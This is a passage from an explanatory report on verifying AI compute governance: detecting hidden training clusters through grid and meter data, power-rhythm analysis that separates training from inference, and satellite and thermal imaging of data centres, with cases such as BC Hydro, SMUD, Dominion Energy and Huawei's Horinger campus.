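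The inequality depends on how likely the evader thinks detection is, so secret inspections deter less than public ones. It also treats finding one site as catching the whole run. Inspectors who find one of 131 sites still have to trace the rest, and they may not find even one in the first year, since 2,649 visits a year give about a 77 per cent chance of a discovery in that time. But each additional host adds people who could talk. Parshall estimates that a network of 131 sites would need one or two technicians just for repairs, besides the electricians and building staff who might notice the equipment.

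### Cannabis growers and crypto miners

Utilities have looked for hidden loads of this size before. The largest well-documented case is in British Columbia, where the public utility BC Hydro determined that more than 60 per cent of cannabis growing operations were stealing electricity, at a cost of about $100 million a year. Parshall estimates from police records that each operation used 20 to 32 kW for lighting alone, about the same as a 16-chip cluster. At the peak, growers stole 850 gigawatt-hours a year, only about 1.6 per cent of the utility's sales. Before smart meters, the utility recorded perhaps a tenth of the sites that were stealing.

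BC Hydro's *Smart Metering & Infrastructure Program Business Case* (2011) listed reduced electricity theft among the savings that would pay for new meters. It forecast a 75 per cent reduction, and the Invermere Valley Echo reported that the utility's final report to its regulator put the result at 80 per cent. Both figures are the utility's own, and a critic accused it of inventing theft estimates to justify the project. BC Hydro denied the accusation in a letter in January 2016.

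Energy balancing probably explains only part of the fall in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, but the utility did not start using data from its feeder equipment in the search until October 2014. Most of the earlier decline came from the smart meters themselves and from analysis of meter and transformer data. By the end of 2015, the utility had 9,116 measurement points on its lines, about six per feeder. Even an 80 per cent cut from the peak would leave about 170 gigawatt-hours of stolen electricity a year, enough to power roughly 750 clusters of 16 chips.

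The same letter from BC Hydro reports that electricity theft rose sharply between 2006 and 2011, after a new law let local governments obtain lists of homes with high consumption. Some growers apparently responded by keeping their electricity use off the meter. A regulator that checked only meter readings could expect something similar from operators of hidden clusters, which is a good reason to run both searches.

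Crypto miners resemble AI clusters more closely, since they too run electronics day and night. Parshall collected cases from several countries:

- A utility in Chelan County, Washington, had identified 28 unauthorised mining operations by March 2018 and shut down 19. Its methods included watching for sustained spikes in use.
- Malaysia's national utility found 14,489 premises using stolen power for mining between 2020 and 2025, with losses of RM5.14 billion.
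- In Dagestan, Russia, engineers cut the internet in two villages without warning. Demand fell by 3.2 MW, which they attributed to about 900 mining machines.

China's experience is less encouraging. The government banned mining in 2021 and ordered officials to analyse abnormal electricity use, but Cambridge researchers estimated that China still had 22 per cent of the world's Bitcoin computing that September. Officials in Jiangsu province found 4,502 mining addresses by using internet traffic to the pools that coordinate miners, rather than grid data.

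Nearly all these cases involved theft or a business running on a household tariff, so the utility was losing money and had its own reason to search. It has no such reason to pursue a cluster whose operator pays the commercial rate, and Parshall expects that a regulator would have to ask it to search. Utilities can run large inspection campaigns. Endesa in Spain made about 428,000 fraud checks in 2024 and found 71,000 cases, a success rate of 17 per cent. But checking a meter for tampering is much quicker than searching a factory for two servers.

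### Whose data, and which electricity

Parshall's conclusions apply to a government searching its own territory with grid and meter data it can trust. A foreign verifier would be in a much weaker position, because a state hiding its own project could alter or withhold utility records.

The study also leaves out electricity that never passes through the grid. A small cluster powered by on-site generators like those at Colossus 2 would not show up in either the meter readings or the energy balance.

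The list of candidate hosts excludes data centres and crypto mines, because a treaty would require them to declare their computing and inspectors would visit them separately. No such declarations exist today, and another rack of servers would attract the least attention in these buildings. The figures for commercial buildings come from a 2018 survey, which predates most of the recent construction. The most efficient servers, which use newer chips, need about 15 kW instead of 26 for the same computing power, so a smaller host could conceal them.

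### Privacy and the Sacramento case

A search like this would examine the records of millions of customers who aren't suspected of anything. A California court has ruled against a similar programme. For more than a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) searched customers' meter data for signs of cannabis growing and passed names and addresses to the police. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued in 2022 on behalf of a community organisation and one resident.

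Any search based on high electricity use would risk repeating that programme's errors. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that SMUD sent police more than 33,000 tips, although its analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain the consumption. According to court filings that Parshall cites, the threshold fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023, which is an average load of 3.8 kW. Alfonso Nguyen, a resident, says in an account published by the EFF that deputies came to his home twice and falsely accused him of growing cannabis on the second visit. The EFF also alleges that officials targeted Asian residents, and says that owners of Asian descent received more than 85 per cent of the city's related fines.

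Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January, found that SMUD had broken a state law on the confidentiality of customer data. The court ordered SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code unless there was an "ongoing investigation". It rejected the claim under the California constitution and the claims against the city and its police chief, and held that the community organisation had no standing to sue. By March the dispute was over costs, with EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) asking for about $2.1 million and arguing that the ruling protected all 650,000 SMUD customers. A hearing was set for 24 April.

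Parshall mostly sets privacy objections aside but offers a partial reply. A 16-chip cluster uses about seven times SMUD's final threshold, so a search could exclude ordinary homes. Businesses also have weaker protection than households under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and officials can sometimes inspect them under an administrative warrant. These points answer much of the concern over what meter data reveal about life inside a home, but they help less against the Sacramento ruling, which rested on a state statute rather than the constitution. A regulator would probably need a law that clearly allowed it to collect business customers' records from utilities in bulk.

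A legislature could limit the intrusion on customers' privacy by having utilities run the search themselves and report only the accounts that exceed a fixed threshold. Feeder readings are even less sensitive, because each combines the use of many customers. But a regulator would need individual meter readings to find a cluster with its own utility account, and would need to visit the site to find one that draws power through another customer's meter.

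## Telling training from other work by its power pattern

A large training run makes a site's power draw rise and fall regularly, about once a second, and most other computing does not. Power readings taken several times a second could therefore help a verifier identify likely training sites among the many that draw steady power day and night.

### Why training has a rhythm

A training run repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. Each chip runs its own small batch of data through the model to get predictions, then works backwards to find how each weight should change to reduce the errors. The chips then exchange and average their results, so every copy of the model makes the same update. In synchronous training, no chip starts the next batch until the exchange is finished.

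*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that chips draw close to their maximum power while calculating and can drop to near-idle power while exchanging results. Engineers can overlap some of the exchange with the calculation, but most runs still pause at the end of each cycle. The power swings measured in racks of H100s on a large production job were strongest between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz).

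The swings are large because the chips act together. If 10,000 chips each drop by 200 watts at the same moment, the site's power drops by 2 megawatts. If they made the same changes at unrelated times, most would cancel out, and the typical fluctuation would be only about 20 kilowatts, because it would grow with the square root of the number of chips.

During inference, the software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the chips' workload keeps changing. Each new prompt causes a short burst of extra power use. Separate groups of chips serve different users without waiting for one another. The site's power use therefore fluctuates over a wide range of frequencies, with no regular cycle.

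### A test on simulated data centres

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a verifier could find the training rhythm with a single meter on a whole facility. The researchers had no recordings from a real AI data centre, so they simulated one. Their model of how training draws power comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of how AI loads could disturb the grid. Based on published measurements, the model assumes 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, with the chips calculating for 55–80 per cent of each cycle and power falling by about 30 per cent for the rest.

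In each simulated data centre, one main job accounts for 90 per cent of the AI computing's peak power, and the verifier has to tell whether that job is training or inference. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models, share the remainder, so even a facility whose main job is inference has some faint rhythms in its power use. The researchers also made the simulated inference noisy enough to fluctuate more than training at the relevant frequencies.

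The power rhythm of a real training run drifts because every cycle waits for the slowest chip. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. This drift makes the obvious test, looking for a sharp peak at one frequency, less reliable. In the simulation, that test detected 98 per cent of runs with no drift, but only 59 per cent when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23 per cent when it wandered by 0.4 Hz.

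Kimpson and colleagues instead used a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It processes a five-minute recording in three steps:

1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measure how strongly the power fluctuates in each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. Give each frequency a score *L*, the logarithm of its strength relative to the median frequency in the same frame.
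3. Find the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path loses one point for every step it moves up or down the list of frequencies between frames.

The recording's final score is

*V* = (sum of *L* along the best path − steps moved) ÷ 36

A drifting rhythm scores well because the path loses few points by following it. Noise also has a strongest frequency in every frame, but that frequency jumps around, so a path that follows it loses too many points to score well. In one example, an inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

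With the threshold set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, Kimpson and colleagues detected every unconcealed training run when the drift was 0.4 Hz or less, 99 per cent at 0.8 Hz and 96 per cent at 1.5 Hz. The best theoretical detector would have done at most four percentage points better.

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Averaging over a full second reduced detection just as much, because a one-second average of a one-second cycle contains a whole rise and fall. A meter that filters out fast changes before each reading would need about 3.4 readings a second. Even two readings a second is 1,800 times as many as a 15-minute smart meter provides, so the utility data used to search for hidden loads cannot show the cycle.

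With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. The researchers therefore combined the windows in a second test, designed to keep the overall false-alarm rate at about 0.1 per cent however long the verifier watches. If innocent sites behave like the simulated ones, applying this test to all 137 US crypto mines and the 403 large data centres mentioned earlier should produce fewer than one false alarm in total.

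That condition is the main weakness of the result. Published measurements give the training model some support, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. They suggest that a verifier could set the threshold using recordings of the same facility when it was not training. This would work at a declared site with inspectors. At a suspected secret site, nobody could vouch for those recordings, so the verifier would have to use the alternative they mention, generating artificial comparison data from the recording itself.

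### What hiding the rhythm costs

The tests also covered operators who know exactly how the tracker works and try to defeat it. The tracker still caught at least 95 per cent of runs in 43 of the 46 settings tested. The most effective evasion strategy tested escaped detection in 13 per cent of day-long observations. Watching for longer would not help much, because the tracker would never have raised an alarm for 25 of the 200 simulated runs.

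But in small-scale training tests, the most effective concealment methods needed 93–267 per cent more compute to reach the same result, with the strongest at the lower end. An extra 93 per cent would raise the cluster needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP from 32,000 H100s to about 62,000. The extra chips and electricity would leave more evidence elsewhere. However, the tests used a model with only 30 million weights, and the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different. The researchers tested eight strategies, and someone may find one that needs less.

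### Measurements closer to the chips

Sensors inside the building have produced better evidence, because researchers could test them on real hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights, because memory speed limits that step and the chip draws less power.

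They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings without having seen that disguise before. It caught 48–88 per cent of the fourth, and at least 98 per cent after the researchers added a rule for recognising the weight update. The disguises slowed training by 28–69 per cent. These slowdowns broadly agree with the simulation, although the methods and the place in the power supply were different.

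*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that needs no extra sensor because it uses nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. It reads them once a second. In tests on nine types of chip, it was 98.2 per cent accurate, with a false-positive rate of about 3 per cent. Accuracy fell to 43–87 per cent on the hardest disguised work. One reading a second is probably enough because the classifier has several kinds of data about each chip, while a facility meter measures only total power.

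The counters are useful to a cloud company checking its customers, because customers normally cannot change what the host machine reports. An operator who owns the chips can falsify the readings, and Rahman and Tajdari assume that tamper-resistant hardware prevents this. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install it inside the server and protect it from tampering.

A third approach is to flag anything that differs from permitted work instead of learning to recognise training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 while it was idle or doing inference, then flagged any later recording that looked different. This caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000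 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine the results across chips.

Kimpson's method also depends on complete and honestly made reference recordings. If the verifier forgets to record a permitted kind of work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which make the mistake obvious. But if the recordings include training, the monitor can miss hidden training, with no alarm to reveal the mistake. An undeclared site has no declared work to record as a reference.

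These experiments used one chip or one server, but the rhythm depends on many chips acting together. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured jobs on up to 64 H100s at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, taking ten readings a second. Power fluctuations during training and fine-tuning grew linearly with the number of servers. If the servers had fluctuated independently, the total fluctuation would have grown only with the square root of that number. When 64 chips were training an image generator, power ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts, with the largest swings when the job paused to test the model.

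Vercellino and colleagues also cite measurements of peak power draw in cloud data centres. Training servers peaked together, so their combined draw came within about 3 per cent of the available power, while inference left about 21 per cent unused at its peak. Vercellino's team took their own measurements using software on the servers, with the laboratory's cooperation. They calculated whole-facility power profiles from these readings and did not meter a facility from outside.

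| Study | Sensor | Access needed | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility meter, 2 or more readings a second | The site's power supply | Simulation | 96–100% detection, 1% false alarms |
| Vercellino and colleagues | Server software, 10 readings a second | Operator's cooperation | Up to 64 H100s | Power profiles, no classification test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters, 1 reading a second | Software and tamper-proof readings | Nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy |
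| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million readings a second | Inside the server | One H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Current probe, 200,000 readings a second | Inside the server, with reference recordings | One H200 | 99.9% of training windows caught |

The chip-level results do not automatically carry over to an outside meter. A chip's power can change within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that power supplies slow changes at the facility level to about 50 milliseconds. This smoothing preserves a one-second rhythm but blurs most of the fine detail a probe can measure. In the terms used at the start, methods that work inside the server can establish correctness at a known site, but only the outside meter could help with completeness.

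### A real data centre seen from the grid

The closest thing to a test on a real facility comes from Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2025, when an outage left a single transmission line supplying an area that included a 100 MW data centre. Power on that line swung by 10–15 MW and set off overload alarms. Measurements at nearby substations showed that the swings, which had first looked like grid instability, came from one of the data centre's two supply connections. Recordings from before the outage showed the same swings.

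Dominion's engineers used phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that many utilities already have at substations to monitor the grid. PMUs report tens of times a second, far faster than the tracking method requires. According to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from the US national laboratory PNNL, they are highly effective for slow oscillations and have trouble only with faster ones. A utility may therefore already hold suitable data for some large sites. The sensor has to be fairly close to the site, because the Dominion swings spread over several lines and transformers further up the grid, and the nearest power station showed no noticeable response. Parshall is more optimistic about recognising training upstream of the facility meter.

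The Dominion recordings cover about a year and support some of the simulation's assumptions but not others. The main rhythm was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 Hz during the incident a year later, both within the range that Kimpson and colleagues searched. In December 2024 it drifted continuously, much as they assumed. But the most common rhythm was 0.2 Hz, below their lower limit of 0.3 Hz. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. The swings at the site also had harmonics, which are weaker fluctuations at multiples of the main frequency, and some of those would fall inside the original range. Nobody has published a test of the tracker on these data.

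A second paper from Dominion, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), calls the site an AI training load. Its method divides recordings into periods with similar power patterns, and it correctly marked all five bursts of faster activity in a three-hour sample. But Mishra and colleagues assume that the site does training and do not compare it with an inference site.

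Nobody has yet published a test that classified a real facility as training or inference from its outside meter, mainly because data are scarce. Participants in a March webinar said that measurements from actual data centres are very hard to get, according to NASPI (2026), a forum for users of grid sensors. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips but do not yet have the equipment. A convincing test would need recordings from several training sites and several inference sites, and operators' logs confirming what each was doing. Even a handful of each would show whether the simulated false-alarm rate is roughly right.

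### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects a rhythm in power use, whatever its cause. Kimpson and colleagues note that some inference could look like training, for example when an operator runs a large batch of prepared questions through many chips in step. Hardware can also produce a rhythm, as when an Nvidia A100's power controls created a fluctuation at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the workload varied. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the controls on different chips are not synchronised and their fluctuations would partly cancel.

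Outside computing, the best-known source of similar disturbances is the electric arc furnace, which melts scrap steel. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, issued an alert in May naming AI training and arc furnaces as the loads most likely to set off sustained oscillations. A furnace near one Dominion data centre caused fluctuations over a broad range of frequencies rather than a narrow line, so the tracker might not confuse furnaces with AI training. Faulty backup power equipment at the same data centre, which was not an AI training site, caused an oscillation for more than two hours, but its frequency was above 14 Hz, well outside the search range.

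This signal could be most useful for telling AI clusters from crypto mines, because their total electricity use looks so similar. Mining machines don't need to wait for one another after each calculation, so their power use should not rise and fall together. This is an inference from how mining works, and no one has tested it at a facility meter.

Detecting a rhythm also does not show that a site has broken a rule, because many sites may legally train small models or fine-tune existing ones, and these jobs have rhythms too. To estimate a run's size, a verifier would need the site's total energy use. When the operator is trying to hide, Kimpson and colleagues regard that figure as only a weak limit on how much computation the site could have done.

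### Training that shows no rhythm

In asynchronous training, chips do not all wait for one another, so their power use need not rise and fall together. Choukse and colleagues say that asynchronous methods can make models less accurate or training less reliable, which is why large runs are mostly synchronous. If these methods improve, more large runs could become asynchronous, and the tracker would miss them even if their operators were not trying to hide them.

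When a training run is split among many sites, the chips at each site usually still synchronise after every batch, while the sites exchange results only occasionally. Each site's power draw should therefore rise and fall in its own regular pattern, but by less than if the whole run were at one site. A single A100 in training varied by only a few watts out of about 370, because it had no other chips to wait for. No one has measured how many chips are needed before the pattern is clear at a real building's meter.

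Power smoothing is likely to be the most common problem, because operators have good reasons to install it. Swings of tens of megawatts can strain transformers and, at certain frequencies, damage generator shafts in power stations. Utilities can limit how fast a customer's power changes and how strongly it fluctuates at sensitive frequencies. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as an example of a range a utility might restrict, which includes the entire training rhythm.

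They tested three kinds of smoothing: software that gives chips extra work during pauses, chip firmware that limits how far and how fast power can fall, and energy storage in the racks. They recommend a combination. Smoothing has to be thorough to hide a run from the tracker. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, removing half the swing near the training frequency reduced detection by at most two percentage points, while removing 90 per cent or more at some frequencies cut it to 45–63 per cent. Storage large enough to flatten the load completely would leave no pattern for an outside meter to detect. Ko and Zhu found that reducing the fluctuations at the source protected the grid better than adding damping at power stations, so grid operators will probably ask for more smoothing.

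A verifier cannot treat a smooth load as suspicious, since a law-abiding operator may have been told to provide one. At a site that admits inspectors, the verifier can put a meter between the energy storage and the chips. A meter on the storage equipment would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Neither is possible at a site the verifier can only watch from outside. Regulators who require smoothing could ask operators to keep records from the storage equipment, but those records would exist only for sites whose operators had already told the utility what kind of site they were running.

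## Buildings, cooling and heat seen from above

Since a satellite cannot see chips under a roof, analysts look for the equipment that brings in power and carries away heat.

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres by three kinds of equipment that tend to appear together. Cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators are plainer boxes in a row beside the building. A substation connects the site to the grid, and in the United States it looks from above like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. Any one of these can appear at other sites, since hospitals keep generators and factories have substations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, and that a substation beside a data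 hall may serve a neighbour. Substations in China are often indoors, as are some in the United Arab Emirates, so an analyst used to American sites could overlook them.

What an analyst can see in a satellite image depends on how much ground each pixel covers. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Identifying most data-centre equipment requires pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and identifying the small fans on some chillers requires pixels smaller than 30 centimetres. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, photographing the whole United States once would cost about $140 million, and images at that price are unlikely to be the sharpest available. A government with its own satellites would face different costs.

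Open-source analysts start from a lead. Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, searched the county for freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site in Indiana. A search for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, also turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Searching a county this way is feasible, but the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even the largest data centres without a lead, because the buildings may look too generic.

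Construction is the easiest stage to observe. Workers clear the land, lay foundations and put up a steel frame, then add the roof, walls, cooling and substations. Before the roof goes on, an analyst can sometimes see from the foundations how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold. Once the building is in operation, new images may show little change except in the number of cars outside.

### From fans to megawatts

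Epoch AI counts cooling equipment because it can rarely find a site's power use directly. "If you want to estimate power, cooling is pretty useful," its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The equipment must be able to remove heat about as fast as the site uses power.

Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. The estimate for a building is then

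IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. It is between 1 and the overhead factor used in the earlier power calculations, which is 1.2 for a company like Google.

Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good example because a draft air permit describes its cooling towers. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, land clearing began in November 2021. Epoch AI judged that the first building was running by April 2024 because its roof had been finished for six months and the equipment around it had looked complete for five. The second building had three cooling towers by July 2024 and was running by November.

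One of the Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these measurements, Epoch AI estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The permit gives their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry usually counts 3 gallons a minute as about 4.4 kW of cooling, which makes the permit figure about 212 MW, within 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate.

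This confirms how much heat the towers could remove, but not how much the computers produce. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of 1 to 1.2 gives 175–210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each building at Omaha. Spare capacity for hot days and breakdowns may explain part of the difference. An analyst who had only the fan count would have overestimated the IT power by a factor of more than two.

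Epoch AI warns that a cooling unit's true capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. It expects smaller errors for the method as a whole, with 80 per cent of its IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the model gave 77 to 118 per cent of that figure. However, Epoch AI had used the same comparisons to adjust the model, so they are not an independent test.

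Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. An analyst can catch this kind of mistake when the estimate is absurd, but might miss it when the error is smaller and the estimate looks plausible.

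A permit can reveal planned buildings before anyone has cleared the land, and satellite images can then show what workers have built. For example, Fairwater's second phase paused in January 2025, which a permit issued earlier would not have shown.

### Checking company statements

The Federation of American Scientists used images to check what companies had said about two sites. In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said accurately that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground.

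Khazna said in a press release on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. Images from 3 April, 28 May and 10 June show foundation work still in progress, and the visible metal frame was only nearing completion on 22 August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but considers the claim optimistic or timed to make the project look ahead of schedule.

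Khazna originally promised the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The April release moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better. A verifier who relied on the original announcement would have expected a working data centre more than a year too early.

At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, now called Colossus 1, the images provided a check on power because they show three substations. The local utility had said that one could supply 8 MW and another 150 MW. The third looked about as big as the 150 MW one, which suggested another 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement of an additional 150 MW. Counting the cooling equipment gave a range of 200–500 MW, which is consistent with the published 300 MW but too wide to confirm it.

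Photographs from a specially commissioned flight revealed the 20 gas turbines missing from the Colossus permit. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines, fewer than the 15 permanent ones that xAI had permission to run by then. The Federation of American Scientists argues that buyers of satellite images could also have found the extra turbines. This is plausible because the turbines are large and stand outdoors, but somebody already had a reason to look at this site.

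### Huawei's Horinger campus

Analysts have fewer public records in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies Epoch AI's method to Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but their cooling equipment differs greatly. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another had no visible cooling. Neither changed for at least six months. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

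Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have coloured "ghosts". A satellite can record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76 per cent, which would reduce the 286 MW to about 216 MW. The three running buildings account for 170 MW of this. Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. Their estimate is 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the low end of that range is enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

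No outside measurement of Horinger's power or chips is available to test this estimate. Cottier and Bye consider it plausible because the campus would use about 11 per cent of the 910C chips sold, but that total is another Epoch AI estimate. Huawei was also not hiding the campus. Its documents describe the servers, and a local government notice announced a completion filing for the fourth building in September. Horinger is therefore good evidence that outsiders can estimate the rough size of a known Chinese site, but it doesn't help much in judging whether they could find a secret one.

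### Thermal images

Vapour and moving fans reveal that a site is running only if a satellite image happens to capture them. A thermal infrared camera could give more regular evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run continuously.

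SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. It says that heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active. A verifier could use such images to tell a finished but empty building from a working one and to see roughly when new halls start up. At Horinger, for example, they might have shown whether the fourth building was still idle.

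The main claims for this method come from SatVu, which sells the images. Its release gives no error figures, no date for the image, and no comparison with the mine's own records. The Federation of American Scientists thinks thermal images at this resolution would probably show useful detail, but leaves the question to future research. SatVu launched another satellite with the same resolution, HotSat-2, in March 2026, so researchers could now test the method by comparing images of several data centres with their metered power.

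Even in a good thermal image, a 5.5-metre fan like those at Omaha is less than two pixels wide, so the image may show that a row of cooling units is warm without showing how many fans are turning. Cooling towers also release much of their heat by evaporating water, which could make them look cooler than dry chillers removing the same amount of heat. A megawatt of bitcoin mining produces as much heat as a megawatt of AI training, so heat can confirm that a site is using power, but other evidence is needed to identify what the power is for.

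Epoch AI sometimes also uses thermal video from drones to check whether a data centre is operating and what cooling it has. Drones capture much finer detail than satellites, but somebody has to fly them near the site.

### Why small sites blend in

Software could search far more satellite images than a person can. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is the main published test of how well this works for data centers of different sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

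Koopmanschap and Barten's account of the test omits two important figures, the number of sites above 10 MW and the false-alarm rate. If the classifier caught 10 out of 10 large sites, its detection probability could still be as low as 74 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). If it caught 100 out of 100, the lower limit would be 97 per cent. The result for small sites is also weak evidence, because a classifier that caught half of them would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

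False alarms could be the bigger problem. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag about 5,900 of them, several times the estimated number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide. An analyst could dismiss many of these by looking at the images or checking public records, but the work would grow quickly with the false-alarm rate.

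The physical explanation is stronger than the test. Smaller sites use different cooling equipment, which Koopmanschap and Barten compared with the equipment ordinary buildings have.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Heat | Typical cooling | US commercial buildings with this type of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of those above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
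| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Central chillers: 3% |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Two to six small units with outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning: 43% |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has cooling towers of a kind normally used for far larger buildings, and this mismatch makes it stand out. Parshall gives similar proportions for a site with 20,000 H100s, which would need at least 4,000 square metres for the chips and another 1,000 for cooling.

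It disappears at about a tenth of that size. Cooling towers of this type are economic only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site would normally use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Three per cent of US commercial buildings is about 177,000 buildings. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. Better image resolution would not help much, because the equipment is the same.

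More efficient chips need less cooling, so they also raise the size at which a cluster stands out.

### What the images miss

#### Unmapped sites

Epoch AI launched its map, *AI Data Centers*, in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. By August 2026, it covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are still American, although Epoch AI accepts smaller ones abroad to balance the coverage. It mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW are missing.

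Cottier and Bye describe a broad search of China's main data-centre hubs and a closer review of several leading candidates, only two of which looked likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This makes a much larger site in a known hub less likely, but a government that wanted to hide one could build it elsewhere.

#### Time between images

On 12 May 2026, the second AI building in Horinger's South zone was almost complete. The next dated observation in Epoch AI's timeline is from 18 August, 98 days later, when the building was running and had added about 40,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the building had started up soon after the May image, such a run could have finished before the August observation.

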